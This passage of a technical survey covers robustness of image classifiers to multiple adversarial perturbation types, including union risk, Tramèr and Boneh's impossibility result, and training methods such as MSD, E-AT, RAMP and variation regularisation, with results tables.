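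RobustBench ranks models by the lowest accuracy that any accepted evaluation has found, which is sometimes below the AutoAttack figure. The second-ranked model has 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, which would rank it first, but a stronger attack lowered its accuracy to 73.10%. The 16th-ranked model would be fifth with its AutoAttack accuracy of 71.28%, but attacks transferred from the network it was built on reduced that to 64.20%.

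Robust accuracy at one ℓ∞ budget does not show how a model performs at other budgets, where the ranking can change. It also does not account for how often attacks occur. The sixth-ranked model is 1.5 points more accurate than the leader on clean images and 4 points less accurate on attacked ones, so it makes fewer mistakes overall if attackers alter fewer than about 27% of the images.

The omission of other perturbation types is harder to make up for. RobustBench has a separate ℓ2 list, but a model's union accuracy cannot be worked out from two rankings, and neither includes elastic or colour attacks. In the average ranking by Dai and colleagues, a network trained on ℓ2 attacks came second, and the same developers' ℓ∞-trained network came seventh. Yet the seventh-placed network had the best result of all 16 against elastic attacks. A developer who expects bent or shifted pictures could not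 learn this from the network's ℓ∞ accuracy.

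## Networks trained on several perturbation types at once

Training on one perturbation type leaves most published models vulnerable to others. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten models from RobustBench under several norms and found that their worst-case robustness averaged 23.5 percentage points below their ℓ∞ accuracy. ℓ1 attacks did the most damage to the ℓ∞-trained models it profiled. Tramèr and Boneh got much better results by training on several types together than by training on one, but they also proved that this remedy cannot work on some data.

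### Average risk and union risk

Let R(S) be the share of inputs for which some perturbation in the set S causes a wrong answer. For n perturbation types with permitted sets S₁ to Sₙ, Tramèr and Boneh define two error rates:

$$R_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R(S_i), \qquad R_{\text{union}} = R(S_1 \cup \dots \cup S_n)$$

Union accuracy is one minus the union risk. Suppose ℓ∞ attacks fool a classifier on 30 of 100 images and ℓ1 attacks fool it on 40. The average risk is 35%. The union risk is 40% if the 30 images are all among the 40, and 70% if the two groups don't overlap. The union risk is never below the average risk, and it is the relevant figure for security because an attacker can choose whichever type works on a given image.

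Two perturbation types are mutually exclusive if no classifier can bring the average risk below chance, which is 50% when there are two equally common classes.

### A task on which ℓ∞ and ℓ1 robustness exclude each other

Tramèr and Boneh prove that such pairs exist. They use an artificial task that, much like Addepalli and colleagues' model, has one strong input and many weak ones. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The strong feature x₀ equals y with high probability p₀, and each of the d weak features follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1.

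With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. But the sum of all the weak features has a mean of 300y and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time.

An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 0.06 can shift every weak feature from a mean of 0.03y to −0.03y. The sum is then wrong 99.9% of the time, while the strong feature only moves from 1 to 0.94. An ℓ1 attacker with a budget of 2 can change the strong feature from +1 to −1, but applying the same budget to the weak features changes their sum by at most 2, which is negligible next to 300. A classifier that uses the sum therefore withstands ℓ1 attacks but fails against ℓ∞ attacks, and the reverse is true of one that uses the strong feature.

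Combining the features doesn't help, because the two attacks produce inputs that look the same but have opposite labels:

| True label | Attack | Strong feature points to | Weak features point to |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | ℓ∞ | +1 | −1 |
| −1 | ℓ1 | +1 | −1 |
| +1 | ℓ1 | −1 | +1 |
| −1 | ℓ∞ | −1 | +1 |

Let a be the probability that a classifier answers +1 on inputs like those in the top two rows, and b the probability that it answers +1 on inputs like those in the bottom two. Its accuracies under the two attacks are

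$$A_\infty = \tfrac12 a + \tfrac12(1-b), \qquad A_1 = \tfrac12 b + \tfrac12(1-a)$$

These add up to 1 for any a and b, so the average accuracy is 50% against these two attacks and at most 50% against the worst attacks within the budgets. A program that always answers +1 also gets 50%.

The argument extends to other pairs of dual norms, and a similar one covers ℓ∞ noise combined with rotations and shifts. In the similar argument, Tramèr and Boneh lay the features out on a grid and let the attacker move the strong feature to one of N positions. Shifts of up to 3 pixels in each direction give N = 49. A classifier can ignore all 49 positions and rely on the remaining weak features, but it then fails against ℓ∞ noise. With at least 200 weak features and suitable settings, one classifier can keep its error below 10% against ℓ∞ noise and another can do the same against shifts, but any single classifier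 has an average error of at least about 42.5%.

The proof covers every possible classifier, so neither more training data nor a larger network would help on this task. A robustness trade-off is therefore not always a sign of poor training. But the result depends heavily on the budgets. If the ℓ∞ budget in the example falls from 0.06 to 0.01, the sum of the weak features still gives the correct label 97.7% of the time under ℓ∞ attack and almost always under ℓ1 attack, so the trade-off disappears.

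Real images also contain more than just one strong feature and a lot of noise. People recognise a photographed dog under faint noise and under a few bright dots, so some features must survive both. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that current networks are vulnerable because they learn superficial statistics that resemble the weak features, but they don't claim that the task proves anything about photographs. Experiments must therefore determine how severe the trade-off is on real images.

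### Training on the worst attack or on all of them

Tramèr and Boneh based a training method on each of the two kinds of risk. Both methods attack every training image once with each perturbation type. At each update, the "max" strategy trains only on the attacked version of each image with the highest loss, while the "avg" strategy trains on all the versions and averages their losses. The computation needed to generate the attacks grows in proportion to the number of perturbation types.

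They used SLIDE for ℓ1, as in their MNIST tests. When SLIDE changed the same share of pixel values at each step throughout training, the network overfitted to that share and did not become robust in general. They fixed this by drawing the share at random, between 0.5% and 20%, for each attack.

The table gives their results for a wide ResNet on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The ℓ∞ budget is 4/255 and the ℓ1 budget is 2,000/255, or about 7.8.

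| Training | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ℓ∞ only | 92.0% | 71.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| ℓ1 only | 90.8% | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.1% |
| Avg | 91.1% | 64.1% | 60.8% | 59.4% |
| Max | 91.2% | 65.7% | 62.5% | 61.1% |

If one network can't be more accurate than either specialist against the attack that specialist was trained on, its union accuracy can't exceed 66.2%, the lower of the two specialists' scores. Max training comes within about 5 points of that limit and loses almost no clean accuracy. Its union accuracy is 45 points higher than that of ℓ∞ training but only 8 points higher than that of ℓ1 training, so much of the improvement over ℓ∞ training comes from including the ℓ1 attack.

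The two attacks mostly fool the max-trained network on the same images. If its failures under the two attacks were independent, its union accuracy would be about 41%, the product of its accuracies under each attack (65.7% and 62.5%). Some images are apparently easy to classify correctly whatever the attack.

Both jointly trained networks reached 100% accuracy on the training set, so the remaining shortfall appears only on new images. Tramèr and Boneh suspect that the networks memorised more of the training images because they could not find features that resist both attacks.

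Training on ℓ∞ noise together with rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to 3 pixels gave a similar result. The max strategy reached a union accuracy of 65.7%, compared with 8.7% for ℓ∞ training alone and a ceiling of 71.0%. Here training clearly failed to find a better solution that was available. Rotating or shifting a CIFAR-10 image leaves black pixels at its edges, so a program could send images with these pixels to the rotation specialist and all others to the ℓ∞ specialist. That would match both specialists and give an average accuracy of about 77%. The avg-trained network reached only 73.0%, although it had trained on these attacks.

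On MNIST, training on ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks together, with budgets of 0.3, 10 and 2, worked much less well. Networks trained on only one of these types scored 91.1%, 78.5% and 71.8% against that type. The best union accuracy was 52.4%, from max training, almost 20 points below the 71.8% ceiling. Gradient masking partly explains this, since the jointly trained networks learned the same kind of threshold filters as the ℓ∞-trained one. The max-trained network was 75.7% accurate against PGD with an ℓ2 budget of 2, but only 56.0% accurate against all the ℓ2 attacks combined. The training attacks therefore missed many of the examples that should have been used in training. Tramèr and Boneh suggest training on gradient-free attacks or using methods with provable guarantees, but both require a lot of computation.

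### Attacks that mix types

A network with high union accuracy can still fail if an attacker combines two perturbation types on one image. To keep the comparison fair, Tramèr and Boneh make the attacker split the budget between the types. An attacker who uses a fraction β of the budget for one type has only 1 − β of the other budget left. With β = 1/3, the attacker could rotate an image by up to 10 of the permitted 30 degrees, shift it by up to 1 pixel and add ℓ∞ noise at two-thirds of the usual strength. In practice, they try random rotations and shifts, run an ℓ∞ attack on each result and keep the one that is worst for the network.

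| Data set | Types | Union accuracy | Accuracy under mixed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ℓ∞, rotation and shift | 83.8% | 62.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, rotation and shift | 65.7% | 56.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ and ℓ1 | 61.1% | 58.0% |

Mixing ℓ∞ noise with rotations is much more effective than mixing it with ℓ1 noise. Splitting the budget between two norms can't help an attacker against a linear classifier. The damage from each part grows in proportion to its budget, so the total is a weighted average of the damage from the two full attacks and can't exceed the larger. For example, the earlier classifier with 3,072 weights of ±0.05 loses 4.8 of its margin to an ℓ∞ attack of 8/255 and 1.4 to an ℓ2 attack of 0.5. Using half of each budget removes 2.4 + 0.7 = 3.1, which is less than the ℓ∞ attack removes alone. The same holds for any network that is close to linear around the image, and the drop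 of only 3 points on CIFAR-10 suggests that the trained network is roughly linear there.

Rotations behave differently because using more of the budget doesn't always do more damage. If the budget is 30 degrees and the most harmful angle for an image is 10, an attacker restricted to rotations gains nothing from the other 20. A mixed attacker can rotate the image by 10 degrees and use the rest of the budget for noise. Tramèr and Boneh prove that this makes mixed attacks stronger even against linear classifiers on a version of their artificial task.

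Attacks that mix norms can also succeed against strongly non-linear classifiers. Suppose the same task has weak features of mean 0.02, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03 and an ℓ1 budget of 3. A classifier that uses only the sign of the strong feature and the weighted sum of the weak ones has a union accuracy of at least 65%. A mixed attacker can use two-thirds of the ℓ∞ budget to cancel the average signal in the weak features and a third of the ℓ1 budget to set the strong feature to 0. The input then contains no information about the label, so no classifier can do better than guessing.

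### Choosing the worst norm at every step

Max training runs a separate attack for each norm and compares only the final results. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* proposes making the comparison at every step, with a method called multi steepest descent (MSD). From the current perturbation δ, MSD computes one gradient and uses it to take three trial steps, one suited to each norm:

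$$\delta_p = \Pi_p\big(\delta + v_p(\delta)\big) \quad \text{for } p = 1, 2, \infty$$

Here v_p is the best small step under the ℓp norm, and Π_p is the projection for that norm's budget. MSD keeps the δ_p with the highest loss and repeats. The attack can therefore start with faint noise over the whole image and later switch to a few large changes, but its final perturbation is always within at least one of the three limits.

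The table gives the paper's results on CIFAR-10 with budgets of 0.03 for ℓ∞, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 12 for ℓ1.

| Training | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 83.3% | 50.7% | 57.3% | 16.0% | 15.6% |
| ℓ2 only | 90.2% | 28.3% | 61.6% | 46.6% | 27.5% |
| Max | 81.0% | 44.9% | 61.7% | 39.4% | 34.9% |
| Avg | 84.6% | 42.5% | 65.0% | 54.0% | 40.6% |
| MSD | 81.1% | 48.0% | 64.3% | 53.0% | 47.0% |

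MSD is 12 points ahead of max and less than 4 points below the ℓ∞ specialist's accuracy on ℓ∞ attacks. On MNIST, its union accuracy was 58.4%, compared with 42.1% for max and 34.9% for avg. The MSD network had fewer threshold filters than the other two and was more robust to gradient-free attacks.

But the other methods may have had worse settings. Tramèr and Boneh's max-trained network reached 52.4% on MNIST with the same nominal budgets, 10 points more than the version in this comparison. They had started training with a third of the budget, which may have helped balance the attacks. MSD seems to need less of this tuning. Across the settings tried on MNIST, about 40% of MSD runs exceeded 50% union accuracy, while only 10% of max runs exceeded even 40%.

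### Training on only two of the three norms

The same property that weakens mixed attacks on linear classifiers also offers a way to train with less compute. If a linear classifier withstands every ℓ1 change and every ℓ∞ change within the budgets, it also withstands every weighted average of the two. These averages form a much larger region, the convex hull. Croce and Hein (2021) calculated how much ℓ2 robustness follows from robustness over this region in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single $l_p$-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*.

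For CIFAR-10 with an ℓ1 budget of 12 and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the union of the two permitted sets contains all ℓ2 changes only up to about 0.22, while their convex hull contains all ℓ2 changes up to about 0.61. The usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5 fits within the hull, so a linear classifier wouldn't need ℓ2 training. Deep networks are not linear, and Croce and Hein conjectured only that the result would hold approximately for them.

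Their method, E-AT, alternates between ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks and never uses ℓ2. The next table compares it with other methods, all on the same small ResNet architecture with budgets of 8/255, 0.5 and 12. SAT picks one of the three norms at random for each batch, and RAMP is a later method. The accuracies are for networks trained on CIFAR-10 from random weights and tested with AutoAttack. The times are for fine-tuning, where an epoch of ordinary ℓ∞ training took 151 seconds.

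| Method | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Union | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | 83.9% | 40.7% | 68.0% | 54.0% | 40.4% | 161 |
| Avg | 84.6% | 40.8% | 68.4% | 52.1% | 40.1% | 479 |
| Max | 80.4% | 45.7% | 66.0% | 48.6% | 44.0% | 466 |
| MSD | 81.1% | 44.9% | 65.9% | 49.5% | 43.9% | 306 |
| E-AT | 82.2% | 42.7% | 67.5% | 53.6% | 42.4% | 160 |
| RAMP | 81.2% | 46.0% | 65.8% | 48.3% | 44.6% | – |

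E-AT takes about a third as long as max, and its union accuracy is less than 2 points lower. It matches the ℓ2 accuracy of methods that train on ℓ2, which supports the conjecture. MSD's training time falls between the two because it needs only one gradient per step, though it evaluates three trial steps.

MSD no longer has a 12-point lead over max in this comparison. Each result is an average over several runs, with standard deviations of 0.6 to 0.8 points for union accuracy, so max, MSD and RAMP are practically tied. In every row, union accuracy is within 2 points of ℓ∞ accuracy, so almost every image classified correctly under an ℓ∞ attack is also classified correctly under the other two. A model of the same architecture trained only against ℓ∞ attacks scored 48.1% on them, so the best methods are only about 4 points below the ceiling at these budgets.

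A network that is already robust to one norm needs very little extra training to become more robust to others. Croce and Hein trained an ℓ∞-robust network for three more epochs with E-AT, which raised its union accuracy from 7.7% to 42.2%. The extra training took about eight minutes and lowered clean accuracy by one point and ℓ∞ accuracy by four. On ImageNet, a single epoch gave a network some robustness to all three norms.

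The shortcut fails when the ℓ2 budget is too large for the ℓ2 ball to fit inside the convex hull. In *RAMP*, Jiang and Singh (2024) raised this budget to 1.5 and kept the other two unchanged. E-AT's union accuracy was 25.5%, limited entirely by ℓ2 attacks, while max reached 35.6% and RAMP 37.1%. However, max and RAMP both had clean accuracy about 9 points lower than E-AT's.

### Keeping the robustness a network already has

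Jiang and Singh noticed that an ℓ∞-trained network loses much of its ℓ∞ robustness within one epoch of fine-tuning on ℓ1 attacks. Their method, RAMP, tries to prevent this by attacking each image in the two norms that conflict most, usually ℓ∞ and ℓ1. It trains on whichever version has the higher loss, as max does, and adds a penalty:

$$L = L_{\max} + \lambda \cdot \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\infty \,\|\, p_1\big)$$

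The second term measures how much the network's predicted probabilities under the ℓ1 attack, p₁, differ from those under the ℓ∞ attack, p_∞. RAMP applies it only to images that the network still classifies correctly under the ℓ∞ attack, so that learning to resist ℓ1 attacks doesn't undo those correct answers. RAMP also mixes in part of the weight update from ordinary training on clean images, in each layer where that update points in a similar direction to the adversarial one. The ordinary training adds 6 seconds to a 78-second epoch, and the whole method is slower than E-AT but faster than max.

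RAMP's advantage over E-AT is clearest in larger networks. The table shows results for ℓ∞-trained networks after fine-tuning, with ImageNet budgets of 4/255 for ℓ∞, 2 for ℓ2 and 255 for ℓ1.

| Network | Method | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 with extra data | E-AT | 89.6% | 54.4% | 58.0% | 51.6% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 with extra data | RAMP | 90.6% | 54.7% | 57.9% | 53.3% |
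| ImageNet, XCiT-S | E-AT | 68.4% | 38.1% | 23.8% | 23.4% |
| ImageNet, XCiT-S | RAMP | 66.0% | 35.7% | 30.0% | 29.1% |

On CIFAR-10, RAMP's union accuracy is less than 2 points below its ℓ∞ accuracy, so the ℓ∞ attack is again almost the only limit. On ImageNet, ℓ1 attacks limit union accuracy most. RAMP gains nearly 6 points of union accuracy there but loses 2.4 points each of clean and ℓ∞ accuracy. The comparison doesn't include max, which was almost level with RAMP when Jiang and Singh fine-tuned a small network at two other sets of budgets (60.0% against 60.1%, and 36.6% against 36.9%). *S2O* (2026) adds to RAMP a penalty based on weight statistics, and reports the highest union accuracy yet at both of those sets of budgets.

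### Separate weights for separate norms

All these methods train one set of weights to resist every norm. *Generalist++* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a separate network on each task, such as ℓ∞ attacks, ℓ2 attacks and clean images. A global network keeps a running average of their weights and periodically copies it back to them so that they don't drift too far apart. Only the global network is used after training, so it takes no more computation to run than an ordinary network. The method covers ℓ∞ and ℓ2 but not ℓ1, the norm that conflicts most with ℓ∞.

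Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Robust CurveMoE*, keep some of the specialised weights in the finished model. They begin with an ℓ1-trained network and an ℓ∞-trained one, with weights θ₁ and θ₂, and connect them by a curve:

$$\phi(t) = (1-t)^2\theta_1 + 2t(1-t)\,\omega + t^2\theta_2, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1$$

Each value of t gives the weights of a complete network. Training adjusts ω so that networks all along the curve resist attacks in the three norms as well as possible. Networks near each end remain best at that end's norm. Zhang and Wang then pick four specialists from the curve, one for clean images and one for each norm. The finished model has four versions of each of three important layers, one from each specialist, and shares all other layers. A small router at each of the three layers selects which version processes the input.

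The table gives results for CIFAR-100 (the 100-class version of CIFAR-10) at the usual CIFAR budgets, and for a 100-class subset of ImageNet at budgets of 4/255, 2 and 75.

| Data set | Method | Clean | ℓ∞ | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | MSD | 54.7% | 17.6% | 15.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Robust CurveMoE | 58.3% | 19.7% | 18.2% |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | MSD | 69.9% | 38.2% | 35.8% |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | Robust CurveMoE | 73.6% | 42.0% | 39.7% |

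Using four versions of each of five layers, instead of each of three, raised union accuracy to 19.5% on CIFAR-100 and 42.9% on the ImageNet subset. Using seven layers gave no further gain, and training on CIFAR-100 took 35 hours, compared with 15 hours for three layers.

Attackers can also target the router. Zhang and Wang tested an ℓ∞ attack that steers the input to the ℓ1 specialist and makes that specialist fail. It reduced accuracy to 14.6% on CIFAR-100 and 38.2% on the ImageNet subset. If the attack kept to the usual ℓ∞ budget, true union accuracy can't be higher than these figures. The model would then be slightly below MSD, which has no router, on CIFAR-100 but still ahead of it on the ImageNet subset.

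Stronger specialists made this problem worse. The default model allows only specialists from points on the curve where the worst accuracy over the three norms is within 2 percentage points of the best available. When Zhang and Wang relaxed this limit to 10 percentage points on the ImageNet subset, accuracy under the standard ℓ∞ test rose from 42.0% to 47.5%, but accuracy under the router attack fell from 38.2% to 15.7%.

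## Training meant to carry over to unseen attacks

Training on several perturbation types requires choosing them in advance, and an attacker can use a type that wasn't chosen. Some researchers have therefore looked for ways to make models robust to unseen attacks by training on known ones.

*Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) defines the source threat model S as the set of perturbations used in training, and the target threat model T as the set an attacker can use at test time. The paper calls an attack unforeseen only if T contains all of S plus other perturbations. If T lies inside S, a low worst-case loss over S is enough for robustness to T.

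The sets of perturbations permitted under different perturbation types usually overlap only partly. In such cases, Dai and colleagues take the union of the two sets as the target and count an image as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under both attacks.

### A bound based on how far the features move

Suppose a network consists of a feature extractor h, which turns an image into a list of numbers, and a final classifier that turns those numbers into class scores. The variation of h over a set of permitted perturbations N is

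$$V(h,N) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{x_1,x_2\in N(x)} \lVert h(x_1)-h(x_2)\rVert_2\Big]$$

For each image, one finds the two permitted versions whose features are furthest apart, then averages that distance over all images. For the linear classifier with 3,072 weights of ±0.05, these versions are opposite corners of the box. At a budget of 8/255, their scores differ by 9.6, twice the change that FGSM causes.

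The theorem limits how much the loss can rise from source to target:

$$L_T - L_S \le \rho\,\sigma\, V(h,T)$$

Here ρ limits how fast the loss changes with the class scores, and σ limits how fast the scores change with the features. The result follows because the worst source image and the worst target image both lie in T, so their features are no further apart than those of the most distant pair in T. σ and ρ limit how much the losses on two images that far apart can differ.

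The difficulty is that the bound uses the variation over T, which the developers don't know. They can measure only V(h,S). This helps if there is an expansion function s, for which

$$V(h,T) \le s\big(V(h,S)\big)$$

holds for every extractor the network could learn. The function must increase steadily and approach zero as its input does, so that a small enough variation on the source guarantees a small variation on the target.

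Dai and colleagues prove that a linear expansion function exists for linear extractors and norm attacks, under a technical condition on the weights. For instance, if the target set T is the same ℓ∞ box as the source set S but with twice the budget, a linear extractor's variation exactly doubles. If S contains only the clean image, as in ordinary training, there is generally no such function, because the source variation is zero whatever the target variation is.

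The condition can also fail for networks with ReLUs. For example, one of the MNIST network's threshold filters reads a corner pixel, which is black in every digit. The filter's output stays at 0 throughout the training box of 0.3, so its source variation is zero, but the output can reach 0.13 at a budget of 0.4, so no expansion function covers that filter. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether the condition holds for neural networks, and they measured it on CIFAR-10 instead. For each source, the table gives the highest ratio of target to source variation among 315 saved versions of ResNet-18. The last column gives the limit for any linear extractor, calculated from the sizes of the permitted sets.

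| Source | Added in the target | Highest measured ratio | Linear limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ∞, 16/255 | 1.72 | 2 |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ2, 0.5 | 1.00 | 15.9 |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | ℓ2, 1 | 1.14 | 2 |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 16.12 | 3.5 |

The finite ratios are encouraging, but they describe only these networks, not every network that training could produce. The last row is also far above the linear limit, so a linear model badly underestimates how much the features can move once an attack leaves the ℓ2 ball.

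The bound is a very loose prediction of the loss. One network trained at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 had a source loss of 0.93 and a variation of 4.90. With ρ = √2, the value for the usual classification loss, the bound at 16/255 is 0.93 + √2 × 1.72 × 4.90 = 12.85. The measured loss was 2.44, slightly above the 2.30 that results from giving all ten classes equal probability. For a network trained to have low variation, the bound was 3.64 and the measured loss was 1.76.

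In two of the 12 predictions that Dai and colleagues report, the measured loss was above the supposed upper bound. Both predictions used the ratio of 1.14, so the search probably failed to find the most distant pair at the larger ℓ2 budget.

### Variation regularisation

The bound suggests a training method, which adds the source variation to the usual objective:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\max_{x'\in S(x_i)} L(f(x'),y_i) + \lambda \max_{x',x''\in S(x_i)}\lVert h(x')-h(x'')\rVert_2\Big]$$

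The first term is ordinary adversarial training, and λ sets the strength of the second. For a norm attack, the program estimates the second term with a variant of PGD:

1. Start from two random points in the permitted set around the image.
2. Compute the features of both and the distance between them.
3. Move each point a small step in the direction that increases the distance, and project it back into the set.
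4. Repeat, ten times in the main experiments, and add λ times the final distance to the loss.

This search looks for two permitted images whose features in the network differ as much as possible. Unlike ordinary PGD, it doesn't use the label. In the main experiments, Dai and colleagues used the class scores as the features.

Their tests include two attacks that aren't limited by a norm. StAdv shifts pixels along a smooth pattern, much like the elastic attack, and ReColorAdv changes colours by a similar rule across the whole picture. The table gives results for ResNet-18 networks, and each target column counts only cases where the network also withstands the source attack. The union covers the source and all four targets, including ReColorAdv, which added almost no errors for the ℓ∞-trained networks. ImageNette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

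| Data set and source | λ | Clean | Source | ℓ∞, 12/255 | ℓ2, 1 | StAdv | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 0 | 82.8% | 47.5% | 28.1% | 24.9% | 4.4% | 2.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 0.5 | 72.9% | 48.8% | 33.7% | 24.4% | 18.6% | 12.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ with TRADES | 0 | 82.7% | 49.2% | 31.0% | 28.0% | 5.3% | 3.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ with TRADES | 0.5 | 79.1% | 49.0% | 32.1% | 26.5% | 16.2% | 11.8% |
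| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 0 | 88.5% | 66.7% | 6.4% | 34.7% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 1 | 85.2% | 67.4% | 13.4% | 40.7% | 34.4% | 11.8% |
| ImageNette, ℓ∞ | 0 | 80.6% | 49.6% | 32.4% | 49.6% | 34.3% | 25.7% |
| ImageNette, ℓ∞ | 0.1 | 78.0% | 50.8% | 35.6% | 50.8% | 42.4% | 31.8% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 0 | 54.9% | 22.7% | 12.6% | 14.4% | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 0.2 | 49.0% | 25.0% | 16.5% | 15.8% | 5.0% | 3.5% |

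The regulariser helps against larger ℓ∞ budgets and helps most against StAdv. Accuracy on the source attack hardly changes, but clean accuracy falls by 10 points for the ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 network and by 13 for a wide one. Dai and colleagues suspect that the smoother decision boundary prevents the network from fitting some images.

TRADES is a better starting point than plain PGD training. Even without the regulariser, it provides half of the gain at 12/255 and barely lowers clean accuracy. In general, though, Hou and Liu consider the improvement across budgets from redesigned losses such as TRADES marginal. Adding the regulariser to TRADES gives nearly the same union accuracy as adding it to PGD training (11.8% against 12.6%), with clean accuracy 6 points higher.

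Gradient masking is unlikely to explain the gains against larger norm budgets, because Square Attack found no errors that the rest of AutoAttack had missed. The gains against StAdv are less certain, since that attack relies on gradients.

Training still works much better when the attacks are known in advance. Dai and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 directly on all four target attacks with the max strategy, and it reached a union accuracy of 27.2%, compared with 10.6% and 11.3% for the regularised networks in the same test.

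The regulariser can also help against a stronger search for the same type of perturbation. Without it, a network trained on ten-step ReColorAdv overfitted to that attack, and its accuracy fell from 86.6% to 39.1% when the attack ran for 100 steps. The regulariser raised accuracy at 100 steps to 72.9%.

Training takes up to three times as long as ordinary adversarial training, but a faster version keeps most of the benefit. With one gradient step for both the attack and the variation, the ℓ2-trained network had a union accuracy of 10.1%, compared with 11.8% for ten steps.

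### Stability when the training and test attacks differ

The variation bound compares two attacks. *Algorithmic Stability Based Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Training* (Tian and Mao, 2025) instead compares a network's loss on new images with its loss on training images, both under a single test attack J. The network is trained on an attack π, which may differ from J. A low loss on attacked training images is of little use if the network has merely memorised them.

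The analysis compares two hypothetical training runs on data sets that differ in one image. If the two sets of weights end up close together, no single image matters much, and the loss on new images should be close to the loss on the training images. Adversarial training complicates this because attacks depend on the weights, so a small difference in weights changes both the training and test images.

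Tian and Mao call this sensitivity expansiveness:

$$q_c(J) = \sup_{x,y}\;\sup_{\lVert w-w'\rVert>c} \frac{\lVert J(x;y,w)-J(x;y,w')\rVert_2}{\lVert w-w'\rVert_2}$$

The numerator is the distance between the attacked images that two versions of the network produce from the same original, and the denominator is the distance between their weights. Pairs of weights closer than c don't count. If J has bounded expansiveness even at c = 0, the expected gap between test and training loss is at most

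$$\big(L_x\,q(J)+L_w\big)\,\frac{2L_w}{n\beta}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\Big(2+\frac{q(\pi)\,\Gamma}{\beta}\Big)^{t}$$

where n is the number of training images and T the number of training steps. L_x and L_w limit how fast the loss changes with the image and the weights, and Γ and β do the same for the gradient used to update the weights. The two attacks enter separately. The test attack's expansiveness multiplies the whole bound, while the training attack's expansiveness compounds at every step.

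For a fixed number of steps, the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/n. But the sum at least doubles with every step and exceeds 10¹⁵ after 50 steps, so no realistic data set would make the bound small. The bound is more useful for showing which properties of an attack matter than for predicting a loss.

The guarantee weakens when the test attack uses the sign of the gradient, because the sign function jumps at zero. Suppose one entry of the gradient is 0.001 for one set of weights and −0.001 for a slightly different set. At a budget of 8 grey levels, FGSM raises that pixel by 8 in the first case and lowers it by 8 in the second. The attacked pixels are 16 levels apart however close the weights are, so the ratio of the pixel difference to the weight difference has no upper limit.

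Ignoring pairs of weights closer than c keeps the ratio finite, but larger data sets tend to bring the two sets of weights closer together, so more pairs fall below any fixed c. For those pairs, the proof has to assume that the attacked images lie at opposite corners of the box. This adds a term of up to L_x · 2ε√d, where d is the number of pixel values. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 2ε√d is about 3.5, and collecting more images doesn't reduce it. The real gap may keep shrinking after this upper bound stops, as Tian and Mao acknowledge.

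One experiment replaced the sign of the gradient g in PGD with tanh(γg), a smooth curve that approaches the sign function as γ grows. Lower values of γ gave smaller gaps between training and test error on CIFAR-10. At γ = 100,000, test error began to rise halfway through training, the usual symptom of robust overfitting, but at γ = 10 it didn't. The networks trained on the smoother attacks were still vulnerable to ordinary sign-based PGD, even on their own training images.

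A small γ makes the attack weaker as well as smoother, because each step is roughly proportional to the gradient and pixels with small gradients hardly move. A weaker training attack could narrow the gap by itself. Tian and Mao also tried steps suited to other norms, which don't shrink with the gradient, and nearly all of these produced gaps above 30 points. The exception that clearly generalised well was the ℓ1 step, which changes only one pixel value at a time and so is also a weak attack in a few steps.

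### Training on a learned measure of similarity

Another approach is to train against a much broader set of perturbations. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) tried to train against every change that people wouldn't notice. No formula defines that set, so they approximated it with LPIPS, which measures how differently a neural network responds to two images.

To compute the measure, a program passes both images through a network and records the output of every layer. At each position in a layer, it scales the list of channel values to length 1, so that only their pattern counts. It then divides each layer's values by the square root of the number of positions and joins all the layers into one long list φ(x). The distance is

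$$d(x_1,x_2)=\lVert\phi(x_1)-\phi(x_2)\rVert_2$$

The original LPIPS also weights the channels in each layer, using weights learned from human judgements. Laidlaw and colleagues left these out because the measure works well without them. Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) uses the usual min-max objective with the constraint d(x′, x) ≤ ε. The distance can be computed with a separate network, usually AlexNet, or with the network being trained, in which case the set of permitted inputs changes as that network's weights change.

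Projecting an image back into this set is hard, because a neural network defines its edge. Their strongest attack, LPA, avoids the problem by maximising

$$L(f(x'),y)-\lambda\max\big(0,\; d(x',x)-\varepsilon\big)$$

The penalty is zero within the limit and grows with distance beyond it. During evaluation, the program searches for a value of λ that keeps the result within the limit. Training uses a faster version that skips the search and sometimes exceeds the limit.

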